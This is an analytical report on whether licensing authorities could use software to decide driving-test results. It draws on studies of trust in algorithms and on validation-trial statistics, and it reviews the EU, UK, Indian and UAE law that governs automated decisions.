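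### A small amount of control

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict school students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could use the model or rely on their own predictions, and the researchers varied how much they could change the model's.

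| Study | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

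The laboratory study had 288 participants and the online study had 816. Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust it by two percentiles as when they could adjust it by ten, even though a two-percentile change hardly matters when the model is off by 17.5. People seem to want some control but care much less about how much they have. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

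A driving verdict is a pass or a fail, so it can't be adjusted slightly, but an authority could let examiners adjust the score behind it. Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100, as in Patna, and an examiner may add or take away up to two marks. Only candidates who scored 58, 59, 60 or 61 could get a different result. If scores were evenly spread between 40 and 90, that would be about 8% of candidates. The machine alone would still decide the result for the rest, but the test would no longer be fully automated.

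A more serious problem with using control to win acceptance is that it could make examiners rely more on a system without showing them whether it is accurate. In these experiments, the model predicted better than the participants, so anything that made people use it more also improved their predictions. The same two-percentile adjustment would presumably make people more willing to use a bad model. An authority should first establish that the system is accurate, and only then offer examiners some control to make it easier to accept.

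### When people prefer the computer's advice

Algorithm aversion is only half of the evidence. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice if they think it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

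For example, one task was to guess a man's weight from a photograph, and everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. Somebody who first guessed 183 and then said 174 moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving the advice a weight of 0.45. That figure would be 0 for somebody who ignored the advice and 1 for somebody who adopted it completely.

| What people estimated | Participants | Average weight when the advice came from "an algorithm" | Average weight when it came from other people |
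|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The two conditions differed only in how the advice was labelled. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected the opposite of what happened. In another experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose the algorithm over another participant as their adviser.

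These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose it. People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for an algorithm's judgement weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. A candidate who fails an automated driving test is in much the same position, because they have their own opinion of how the drive went. A survey showing that the public is comfortable with automated tests would therefore be a poor guide to how people react after failing one.

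A newer study, *In Praise of Computation* (2025), found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not, so an authority shouldn't expect even very good trial results to persuade everyone.

### What experience does to trust

Examiners are professionals, and professionals may rely on algorithms less than other people do. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making predictions about patients. They also cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more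 about a subject relied less on a helpful decision rule and did worse.

Low use is sometimes justified, since a psychologist may know something about a patient that the formula leaves out, and an examiner may have seen a cyclist whom the camera missed. The forecasters' loss of accuracy is better evidence of disuse than the survey, because it shows that following the advice more closely would have helped.

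Expertise doesn't always make people sceptical of automation. Lee and See describe research by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Operators in computerised factories likewise became more accepting after working with computers. A few years of using the Dutch dashboard could therefore make examiners more willing to accept an automated verdict, even though the dashboard only measures the car and wouldn't have shown that a computer can judge traffic.

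### What an explanation adds

Vendors often offer explanations to earn trust. People can rely on an algorithm without an explanation, as Logg's participants did when they followed one they knew almost nothing about. Lee and See expect people to trust automation more when they can understand its method and the method seems suitable. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested in 2015 that transparency could raise or lower trust, because people might feel more comfortable with a simple, transparent model or might see more clearly that it will make mistakes.

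Greater trust would not show that an explanation had done its job. A useful explanation makes people accept more correct verdicts and reject more wrong ones. Suppose that a machine gets 950 of 1,000 verdicts right and an examiner reviews them all, with these invented results:

| | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Errors in the final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 760 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 220 |
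| With explanations | 903 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 92 |
| Machine alone | All 950 | All 50 | 50 |

In this example, the explanations more than halve the number of errors, but entirely because the examiner interferes less with a machine that is usually right. They also make the examiner worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which was the purpose of the review. Removing the examiner would have improved the results further.

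An explanation can help people accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones if they can check it against other evidence. An examiner can look for a missed glance on the video, but "The candidate showed poor anticipation" is much harder to check and sounds equally convincing whether the verdict is right or wrong. Before claiming that explanations help, a developer should therefore show people some wrong verdicts with their explanations and count how many they reject.

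### The examiner who only signs

Automation bias remains a risk even if an authority has an examiner approve each automated verdict as a safeguard. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper, describes this bias as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available.

The more accurate the machine, the less practice an examiner gets at disagreeing with it. If the machine is wrong in 2% of tests, an examiner who reviews 37 a week will see a wrong verdict about every nine or ten days. At 0.5%, they will see one about every five or six weeks. In every other test, approving the verdict immediately is the right decision and saves time.

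Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people monitored an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, missing nearly half, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%. This unexpected result suggests that choosing the most sceptical examiners as reviewers would not guarantee a better check.

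Suppose that reviewers of driving tests caught errors at the same rates. In 1,000 tests with 20 wrong verdicts, the better reviewers would catch about 11 and the others about four. But if each group also wrongly overturned just 1% of the 980 correct verdicts, it would add about ten errors. That would leave about 19 wrong verdicts with the better reviewers and 26 with the others, compared with 20 without any review.

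Reviewers may also fail to form an independent opinion. In the 2016 laboratory study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's prediction before making their own were free to ignore it, yet their predictions differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who hadn't seen it. Moving towards the model helped those participants because the model was good. But a reviewer who moves towards the verdict is much less useful as a check, and their agreement can look like confirmation, as it did in the Dutch simulator study where instructors had already seen the computer's advice.

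The examiner could avoid this by recording a verdict before seeing the machine's. The authority would then have to decide what to do about disagreements. If two Swedish examiners disagree on 7% of drives and make independent errors, each is wrong about 3.6% of the time. Paired with a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, such an examiner would disagree with it in about 55 of 1,000 tests:

machine wrong, examiner right: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.964 = 19

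examiner wrong, machine right: 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.036 = 35

An examiner who overruled the machine every time would correct 19 errors and introduce 35. The final verdicts would be the examiner's own, so the authority would gain nothing from the machine. If the authority sent the disagreements to a second examiner instead, both kinds of error could fall, but about one test in 18 would need extra work.

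The machine could also flag doubtful verdicts, so that the examiner reviews only those. Parasuraman and Riley warn that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignored how rare the problem was. Suppose the machine flags 90% of its 20 wrong verdicts and 10% of its 980 correct ones. The examiner gets 116 flags, of which 98 are false. After a few weeks of finding that about five flags in six are false, many people would stop looking closely, just as some Dutch truck drivers switched off features that gave false alerts.

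Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" to automate a function without due regard for what happens to human performance. The person is left with whatever the designers didn't automate. An examiner who used to observe, question and re-test would instead approve results on a screen, which is probably duller. The examiner could still notice that a camera has slipped or that the wrong candidate's name is on the file. But an authority that claims this review makes the verdicts more accurate should measure whether it does, for instance by adding known wrong verdicts to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

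### An eye test that works without a specialist

In medicine, a regulator has accepted an automated verdict on the strength of a trial. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs first.

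The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its designers decided in advance that the device had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. Specialist readers, who had more detailed images than the device did, gave the reference verdicts.

Clinic staff could therefore rely on the trial and on the regulator that had examined it, much as people rely on an engineer's qualifications, instead of having to develop their own sense of whether the software was any good. Setting the thresholds first also meant that the developer couldn't decide what counted as success after seeing the results.

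The same percentages would look less impressive in a driving test. If 100 people took the test and half were below the standard, a machine that detected 87% of substandard drivers would pass six or seven of them. If it cleared 90% of competent drivers, it would fail five. Whether these errors are acceptable depends partly on what happens next. When the device refers a patient, a specialist can correct a false alarm, and patients it clears should return for regular screening. A driver who wrongly passes normally has no second test that could catch the mistake.

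A reference verdict is harder to establish for driving than for eye disease. Specialists can look at a better photograph of the same eye, but no equally clear picture shows whether a candidate is fit to drive. Even a panel of examiners watching video from several angles would disagree about some drives. The value of the eye-screening device also depended on what it replaced, because many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations, much as many drivers in Bihar got a licence without a test.

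### Pilots in the simulator

Flight tests are much like driving tests, since an examiner watches a person operate a vehicle and decides whether they may continue to do so. Some standards are numerical. In the United States, a candidate for a private pilot's licence must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the chosen speed during a steep turn. A simulator can check both more precisely than an instructor who is also watching the pilot.

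CAE, a Canadian maker of flight simulators, sells a system called Rise that uses simulator data to help instructors assess pilots more consistently. The instructor gets a measured record of the manoeuvre to compare with what they saw, but still grades the pilot. An airline adopting Rise is therefore no evidence that its instructors would accept a fail that software computed without them.

The division of work resembles the one between track tests and on-road tests. Altitude in a steep turn has a fixed tolerance, just as a parking bay has fixed edges. The instructor judges how well a pilot shares work with a colleague during an engine failure, because that depends on context. A simulator can also repeat the same failure for every pilot, which makes it much easier to compare a machine's assessment with several people's. Driving examiners might come to trust measured speeds and distances as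 pilots have come to trust instruments, but that would give them little reason to trust a computer's judgement of a busy junction.

### England's calculated grades

In 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. In larger classes, a statistical model then replaced the teachers' grades. It calculated a spread of grades for the school, based largely on the school's results in earlier years, and assigned them to students in the order of the teachers' ranking.

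If nobody at a school had achieved an A in physics for three years, an outstanding student there would be very unlikely to get one from the model. The method kept national results close to those of earlier years, and Ofqual had tested it against the real exam results from 2019. But a plausible national average did not help a student whose own grade was unfair.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and many could compare their calculated grade with their teacher's. Four days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and let students have their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. The share of A-level entries graded A* or A rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. The teachers' grades were thus much more generous than normal exam results, and the loss of trust in the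 model had not made those grades more accurate.

The most important difference between an automated driving test and England's 2020 exam grading is that the driving test judges something the candidate did. A candidate who is failed for not looking can ask when it happened, while a student in 2020 had no exam paper to reread. That difference would shrink if a driving system used information about people instead of their driving. A system trained on past verdicts might, for instance, learn that candidates at one test centre usually fail and mark down a good driver there. Its overall pass rate could still look normal, as England's national results did, but that driver would have no mistake to correct before the next attempt.

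## What a validation trial must show and what the law allows

To use automated driving verdicts, a licensing authority needs evidence that individual verdicts are right and a law that lets software make them. Plausible overall results would not be enough, just as they were not for England's calculated grades.

### Four claims behind a verdict

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that test developers had plenty of guidance on how to run each kind of study but little on which kinds to run. This encouraged them to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. Kane proposed that developers first write down every inference and assumption leading from a score to a decision, which he called the interpretive argument, and then gather evidence on each step, especially the most doubtful ones. That evidence makes up the validity argument, which shows whether the interpretive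 argument is believable.

For an automated verdict, the interpretive argument comes down to four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors record correctly | Comparison with more precise instruments, in all weathers and with many kinds of driver | Glasses hide a mirror check |
| The score reflects the drive | Agreement with examiners who haven't seen the score, and reruns with one fact changed | The system marks down hard braking for a child |
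| The drive represents the candidate's driving | The same candidates tested twice, on different routes | The route has no cyclists |
| The verdict serves safety | Crash records, and evidence that learners practise useful skills | The system rewards staged glances at mirrors |

The verdict is justified only if all four claims hold. Dubai's two-centimetre positioning, for example, supports only the claim about sensors. Developers publish figures of this kind most often, probably because they are the easiest to collect, as Kane warned. On a track, much of the assessment depends on good positioning. In traffic, the doubtful claims are that the score reflects the drive and that the drive represents the candidate, so most of a trial's budget should go to testing those.

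An authority also needs a complete written standard to check that a score reflects the drive. Sturzbecher and colleagues found in 2008 that German law spread the driving test's requirements across an act, regulations and guidelines, and that no full manual existed. Trained examiners can fill such gaps themselves, but a developer would fill them with thresholds that the authority may never see.

### From one drive to the candidate's driving in general

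Roelofs, van Onna and Brookhuis, in *Developing Driving Task Scenarios for Developmentally Tailored Driving Assessments*, describe a way to reason from a few situations to a driver's general ability. They combine basic tasks, such as merging or turning, with things that make them harder, such as a blocked view. A test then samples from this large set of situations. Their model, called the Rasch model, gives the chance that a driver handles a situation well:

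P = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Eight instructors watched 55 scenes from recorded lessons and estimated how often learners would handle each one safely and without help. Their estimates averaged 19% for learners at the second of four training stages and 74% for those at the last. Under the model, a learner with a 74% chance in an average situation has an 89% chance in one a unit easier and a 51% chance in one a unit harder. The same learner would handle about nine out of ten situations well on a route made up of the easier ones, and about five out of ten on a route made up of the harder ones.

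In principle, software could correct for this by giving more credit on harder routes. The study doesn't yet provide the means to do so, because the instructors only estimated success, and Roelofs and colleagues could not link the difficulty of a scene to features such as a blocked view. A trial should therefore measure the effect of the route directly, by having some candidates drive two routes.

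Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a brief road test is enough for people because there are other reasons to trust the abilities it leaves out: a minimum age, supervised instruction, and long experience of how human abilities develop. There are no comparable reasons to trust a self-driving car's judgement, so passing a road test would not show that the car is safe.

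Their argument is about who is being tested, and an automated driving test still tests a person. A 20-year-old who passes an automated test has had the same lessons and has the same common sense as one who passes with an examiner. Replacing the examiner does not weaken those assurances, although they were never very strong in a country such as Britain, which requires no minimum amount of training.

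But the objection does apply to the judge. An authority can certify a new examiner without testing how they would mark a drive past a funeral procession or through a flooded street, because it can assume they know what these are. It can't assume this of software, even if the software gave the right verdict on a thousand ordinary drives. If something very unusual happens on one drive in 500, a trial of 1,000 drives will probably include only about two such events, and has a 14% chance of including none.

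The authority should therefore also stage unusual events, using actors as the CBR does at its training centre. It should check whether the system recognises when a recording is unlike any it has handled before and refers it to a person. Koopman and Wagner list the ability to detect unfamiliar conditions among the main uncertainties in self-driving cars.

### Setting up a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the system scores real tests while the examiner's verdict alone counts, so an error by the system harms no candidate. The trial could run as follows:

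1. The authority publishes the driving standard and the results the system must achieve. The developer then freezes the software.
2. Examiners hold tests as usual, in cars that record the road, the driver and the car's movements. They never see the system's output.
3. The developer hands over the system's verdicts before anyone has produced a reference verdict.
4. Three examiners from other offices watch each selected recording separately, without knowing either the system's verdict or the original examiner's. The majority decides the reference verdict.
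5. An independent statistician compares the results.

The developer must not have trained the system on any of these drives, and preferably not on any others from the same test centres. Koopman and Wagner warn that developers sometimes train on validation data by accident.

A panel of three can be more accurate than one examiner. If each member is wrong 3.6% of the time, as the Swedish disagreement rate would imply, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.4% of the time. In practice, their errors may not be independent, because all three might miss the same cyclist at the edge of the picture. The trial should report split votes separately, since a system that disagrees with a two-to-one majority may be right.

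Video also leaves out part of what an examiner assesses. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2205*, which sets common rules for driving licences, the examiner must feel safe throughout the test. Someone watching the video can't report that feeling, so the examiner in the car should note for the panel any moment that felt unsafe.

Watching 2,000 drives of 35 minutes would take the panel 3,500 working hours. To use this time well, the trial should review a larger share of borderline drives, where errors are most likely, and then correct for having done so. Suppose that examiners' marks put 2,000 of 10,000 recorded drives near the pass line, and that the panel watches 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 8,000. The system gets 80 of the borderline drives and 10 of the clear ones wrong. Its raw error rate is 4.5%, but its estimated rate across all tests is

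0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%

The trial must also count drives where the system gives no verdict, for instance because of low sun. If a system scores nine in ten drives and is right on 97% of those, it gives a correct verdict on only 87% of all drives.

Even a careful shadow trial would overstate the system's ability, because the examiner still chooses the route. If the examiner sends a candidate back to a roundabout to check a weakness, the system can also score that extra evidence. Before removing examiners from cars, the authority would need a second trial in which the system or a fixed plan sets the route and the examiner only keeps the car safe.

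### Measuring the examiners too

California tried something similar with commercial driving tests, which employers there may give. Federal rules require the state to verify that employers' tests match its own, so it planned to retest a sample of the drivers they had tested and compare the fail rates. Clarke (1995) explains in *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test* that the state first needed to know how consistent its own test was.

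In Clarke's study, 131 drivers took the state's test twice. To separate the effects of examiner and route, some drivers repeated the same route with a different examiner, and others had the same examiner on a different route. The correlation between the two scores was 0.28 when the examiner changed and 0.51 when the route changed. Clarke concluded that the official test was too unreliable to use as a baseline for judging the employers' tests.

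The figure of 0.28 probably understates how consistent the examiners were. The two examiners saw different drives, and the study left out the scores of drivers disqualified for dangerous manoeuvres, on whom examiners would have agreed most easily. But low reliability limits how closely any other test can match the official one. If the official test has a reliability of 0.28, even a perfect measure of driving ability would be expected to correlate with it at no more than 0.53, the square root of 0.28.

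A machine could therefore do badly in a trial because the examiners were inconsistent. To detect this, the trial should compare both the machine's verdicts and the original examiner's with the panel's, using the same method. It shouldn't use the 93% agreement rate from Sweden instead, because both examiners there sat in the car.

### How many drives the trial needs

The false-pass rate is the share of candidates below the standard whom the system passes. Suppose the trial includes 300 such candidates and the system fails them all. If its true false-pass rate were 1%, a result this good would have a probability of only about 5%:

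0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The authority could then be 95% confident that the true false-pass rate is no higher than about 1%. This assumes that the 300 candidates are a random sample of those who should fail, that the panel is right about all of them, and that the system's errors are independent. If half of all candidates are below the standard, the trial needs about 600 tests to find 300. A rate of 1% would still mean 500 false passes for every 50,000 candidates who should fail.

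A good system could miss this target by bad luck. If its actual false-pass rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of making no false passes among 300 candidates. With 2,000 candidates who should fail, the authority could allow up to 12 false passes and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The same system would meet that limit about 79% of the time.

To compare the machine with an examiner, the authority has to choose how much worse a result it would tolerate. Suppose that examiners agree with the reference verdict 93% of the time and the authority would accept up to three points less from the machine. If both really agree with it 93% of the time, the number of tests needed for each is

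n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 / 0.03² = 895

The value 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of accepting a machine that falls three points short, and 0.842 gives an equally good machine an 80% chance of being accepted. If the machine's true agreement is 92%, the trial needs about 2,140 tests per arm to keep that 80% chance.

The formula applies when the machine and the examiner judge separate sets of drives. If they judge the same drives, as in the trial above, and exactly one of them agrees with the panel on 8% of those drives, 550 drives in total are enough. But drives from the same office tend to resemble one another, so more are needed. With 20 drives per office and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the required number rises from 895 to about 1,750.

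A margin of three percentage points may also be too wide. If a machine were worse than examiners by that much, the panel would dispute 3,000 more of its verdicts than of theirs over 100,000 tests. A margin of one point would require about 8,050 tests per arm.

| What the trial should establish | Main assumptions | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate of about 1% at most | No false passes; 95% confidence | 300 candidates who should fail |
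| Agreement no more than 3 points below 93% | Both truly at 93%; one-sided 5%; 80% power | 895 tests per arm |
| Agreement no more than 1 point below 93% | The same | 8,050 tests per arm |
| False-fail rates of 5% in one group and 8% in another | Two-sided 5%; 80% power | 1,060 competent candidates per group |
| A rise in crash involvement from 10% to 11% | Two-sided 5%; 80% power; random allocation | 14,700 drivers per group |

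Power is the chance that the trial detects a difference, or confirms equivalence, when it is really there.

The fourth row shows why an overall result can't show whether the system is fair. A trial of 895 tests might include only 60 candidates with glasses who should fail. Even if the system correctly failed all 60, the false-pass rate for candidates with glasses could still be as high as 4.9%. Breaking results down by route or weather also leaves too few cases in each group.

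Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The authority should therefore name the most important groups beforehand, such as people who wear glasses, and recruit enough of them. It can treat a difference in any other group as a reason for another study.

### What crash records could add

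A shadow trial can show little about crashes, because only candidates whom the examiner passes go on to drive alone. The authority can compare crash rates only among these drivers, between those the machine would also have passed and those it would have failed.

Suppose examiners pass 10,000 candidates and the machine would have failed 400 of them. If 10% of the others crash, the trial could reliably distinguish a crash rate of about 15% among the 400 from that 10%, but not a rate of 11%. A higher rate among the 400 would be good evidence that the machine detects risks that examiners miss, provided that the two groups drive similar distances.

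To compare human and automated verdicts directly, the authority would have to let the machine's verdict count. It would randomly assign candidates to one or the other and follow everyone who passed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in crash involvement from 10% to 11%, it would need about 14,700 drivers in each group. If only a third of them answered a questionnaire, as in the Norwegian study of examiners' impressions, it would have to recruit about 44,000 per group. Matching licences to police or insurance records would therefore be much better. Detecting a rise in injury crashes from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 drivers per group.

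An authority that required this evidence before allowing any automated verdict would be holding the machine to a higher standard than it has ever set for examiners. It could reasonably start by measuring how often the system agrees with examiners and how often it passes drivers who should fail, then use crash records to check the system once it is in use.

### Handing over the decision in stages

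Koopman and Wagner suggest a similar compromise for self-driving cars. Developers can't prove before release that a car is safe enough, so they should gather as much evidence as is practical, start with a small pilot, and commit to learning from near misses. They also warn developers not to set a low initial standard on the assumption that later updates can fix the faults.

A licensing authority could hand over the verdict in this order:

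1. The system scores tests in secret.
2. The examiner records a verdict before seeing the system's, and a second examiner settles any disagreement.
3. The system alone decides manoeuvres on a track.
4. The system alone decides on-road tests with a clear result, and examiners decide the rest.
5. The system decides every test.

Each stage should have a required result and a rule for returning to an earlier stage. The authority might reasonably stop at the fourth stage for good, leaving borderline and unusual drives to examiners while most candidates still get an automated verdict.

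From the third stage on, the authority would need to look for false passes itself, because nobody appeals against a pass. For example, examiners could review 300 randomly chosen passes a month without seeing the scores. If 1% of passes are normally wrong, they should find about three. An alarm set at seven wrong passes would go off by chance about once in 30 months. If the share of wrong passes rose to 3%, the alarm would have about a 79% chance of going off in the first month.

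### Updates and appeals

Every software update could change who passes. Koopman and Wagner note that self-driving developers can't practically repeat a full road trial for each update. An automated driving test is easier to recheck, because the authority can keep the recordings and reference verdicts from its trial and run each new version on them overnight.

A comparison of the old and new software versions should look at which verdicts changed as well as the total number of errors. If the old version was wrong on 30 of 1,000 drives and the new one is wrong on 30 different drives, the error rate is the same but 60 people would get a different result. The developer must not have access to the stored drives, or it may tune the software to them. The authority would also have to add new recordings regularly as cars, cameras and roads change. If the system chooses the route, old recordings can't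 show where a new version would have sent the candidate, so some updates would still need test drives.

Appeals are for candidates the system wrongly failed. An examiner who doesn't know why the system failed the candidate should watch the recording of the drive and reach a fresh verdict. If the examiner would have passed the candidate, the authority could overturn the fail or offer a free retest. Overturning the fail is fairer if the recording shows the whole drive clearly. The authority should publish the number of appeals and how many succeed, but bear in mind that many people will book another test instead of appealing.

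### Who answers for a wrong pass

Suppose the system passes someone who never checks for cyclists, and a month later they hit one. The driver is responsible for how they drove. The cyclist might also blame the authority or the developer, but would probably have to show that a proper test would have prevented the crash.

That would be difficult because, in the British repeat-test study, a third of the candidates who failed the first test passed another within days, so correctly failing the driver might only have delayed the licence. The case would be stronger if the authority had ignored a known fault in the system that affected many tests.

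The authority should remain publicly answerable for every verdict, because it chose the system and issues the licence. Its contract can require the developer to pay for defects and to log which software version scored each test. An attendant who only keeps the car safe shouldn't take the blame for the verdict.

In the EU, an authority that rewrote the scoring software could also take on the provider's duties, if the law classes the system as high-risk. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that organisations which modify or rebrand a high-risk AI system may take on those duties.

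### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a driving licence has such an effect. The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

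A licensing authority would probably need such a law, because consent must be freely given, and it hardly would be if the automated test were the only way to get a licence. An authority that let candidates choose a human examiner instead would have a better case for relying on consent.

Having an examiner sign the result may not avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an examiner who nearly always approves the computer's result may not make the decision a human one.

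The licensing directive is a bigger obstacle because it is written throughout for human examiners. As part of an overall assessment, the examiner must judge whether the candidate drives defensively and considerately. Car examiners must be at least 23 and have held a licence for three years. The authority must supervise them every year and watch each one at work at least once every five years.

The directive does not expressly ban automated verdicts, but software can't meet these conditions. An EU country would therefore probably need the directive changed before it could let software, rather than an examiner, decide the result. Countries may test manoeuvres on a closed track, but the same marking rules apply there, and the test must also include at least 25 minutes on the road. The directive does allow countries to use simulators to test how candidates react to hazards.

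Countries must apply most of the new rules from 26 November 2029. Until then, the European Union's *Directive 2006/126/EC* (2006) remains in force, and it too sets standards for the "persons" who conduct driving tests. Under the new directive, the European Commission can update the standards for examiners in response to technical developments, but that power alone may not allow it to remove the examiner from the marking rules.

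### Whether the AI Act treats a driving test as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of use, none of which names driving tests. The closest is education and vocational training, which includes evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring behaviour during assessments, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A driving test evaluates what someone has learnt, but a licensing authority isn't obviously an educational institution. The argument that the test falls under this area is stronger for lorry drivers, who need the licence for work.

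Annex III also covers safety components in road traffic, but that category concerns running traffic infrastructure. A system that inferred nervousness from a candidate's face could fall under another heading, emotion recognition.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026. Market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

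If automated driving tests are high-risk, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Keeping an examiner involved would not change the classification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement is required of high-risk systems but does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Because the classification is uncertain, an authority would be wise to plan for these duties from the start.

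### Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the rule on automated decisions. Organisations may make these decisions in more circumstances if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and a quick signature might not count as meaningful involvement.

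British candidates already have a limited remedy under the Road Traffic Act 1988. A magistrates' court, or a sheriff in Scotland, can decide whether the examiner conducted the test according to the regulations. If the examiner didn't, the court can order a refund of the fee and allow an earlier retest, but it can't turn a fail into a pass. If software reached the verdict, a candidate might have to argue that a faulty camera meant the test broke the regulations.

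India's Central Motor Vehicles Rules 1989 assign the driving test to the licensing authority or a person authorised by the state government. They list what the candidate must be able to do but not how to measure it, which is probably why states can adopt automated tracks under the same rules that inspectors follow. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives Indians no general right to have a person review an automated decision, so any appeal would depend on state procedures or the courts.

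The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law lets people object to automated decisions that have legal or serious effects on them. But it exempts government bodies that control or process personal data, which appears to include Dubai's RTA. A candidate who fails the new yard test would therefore have to rely on whatever review the RTA chooses to offer.
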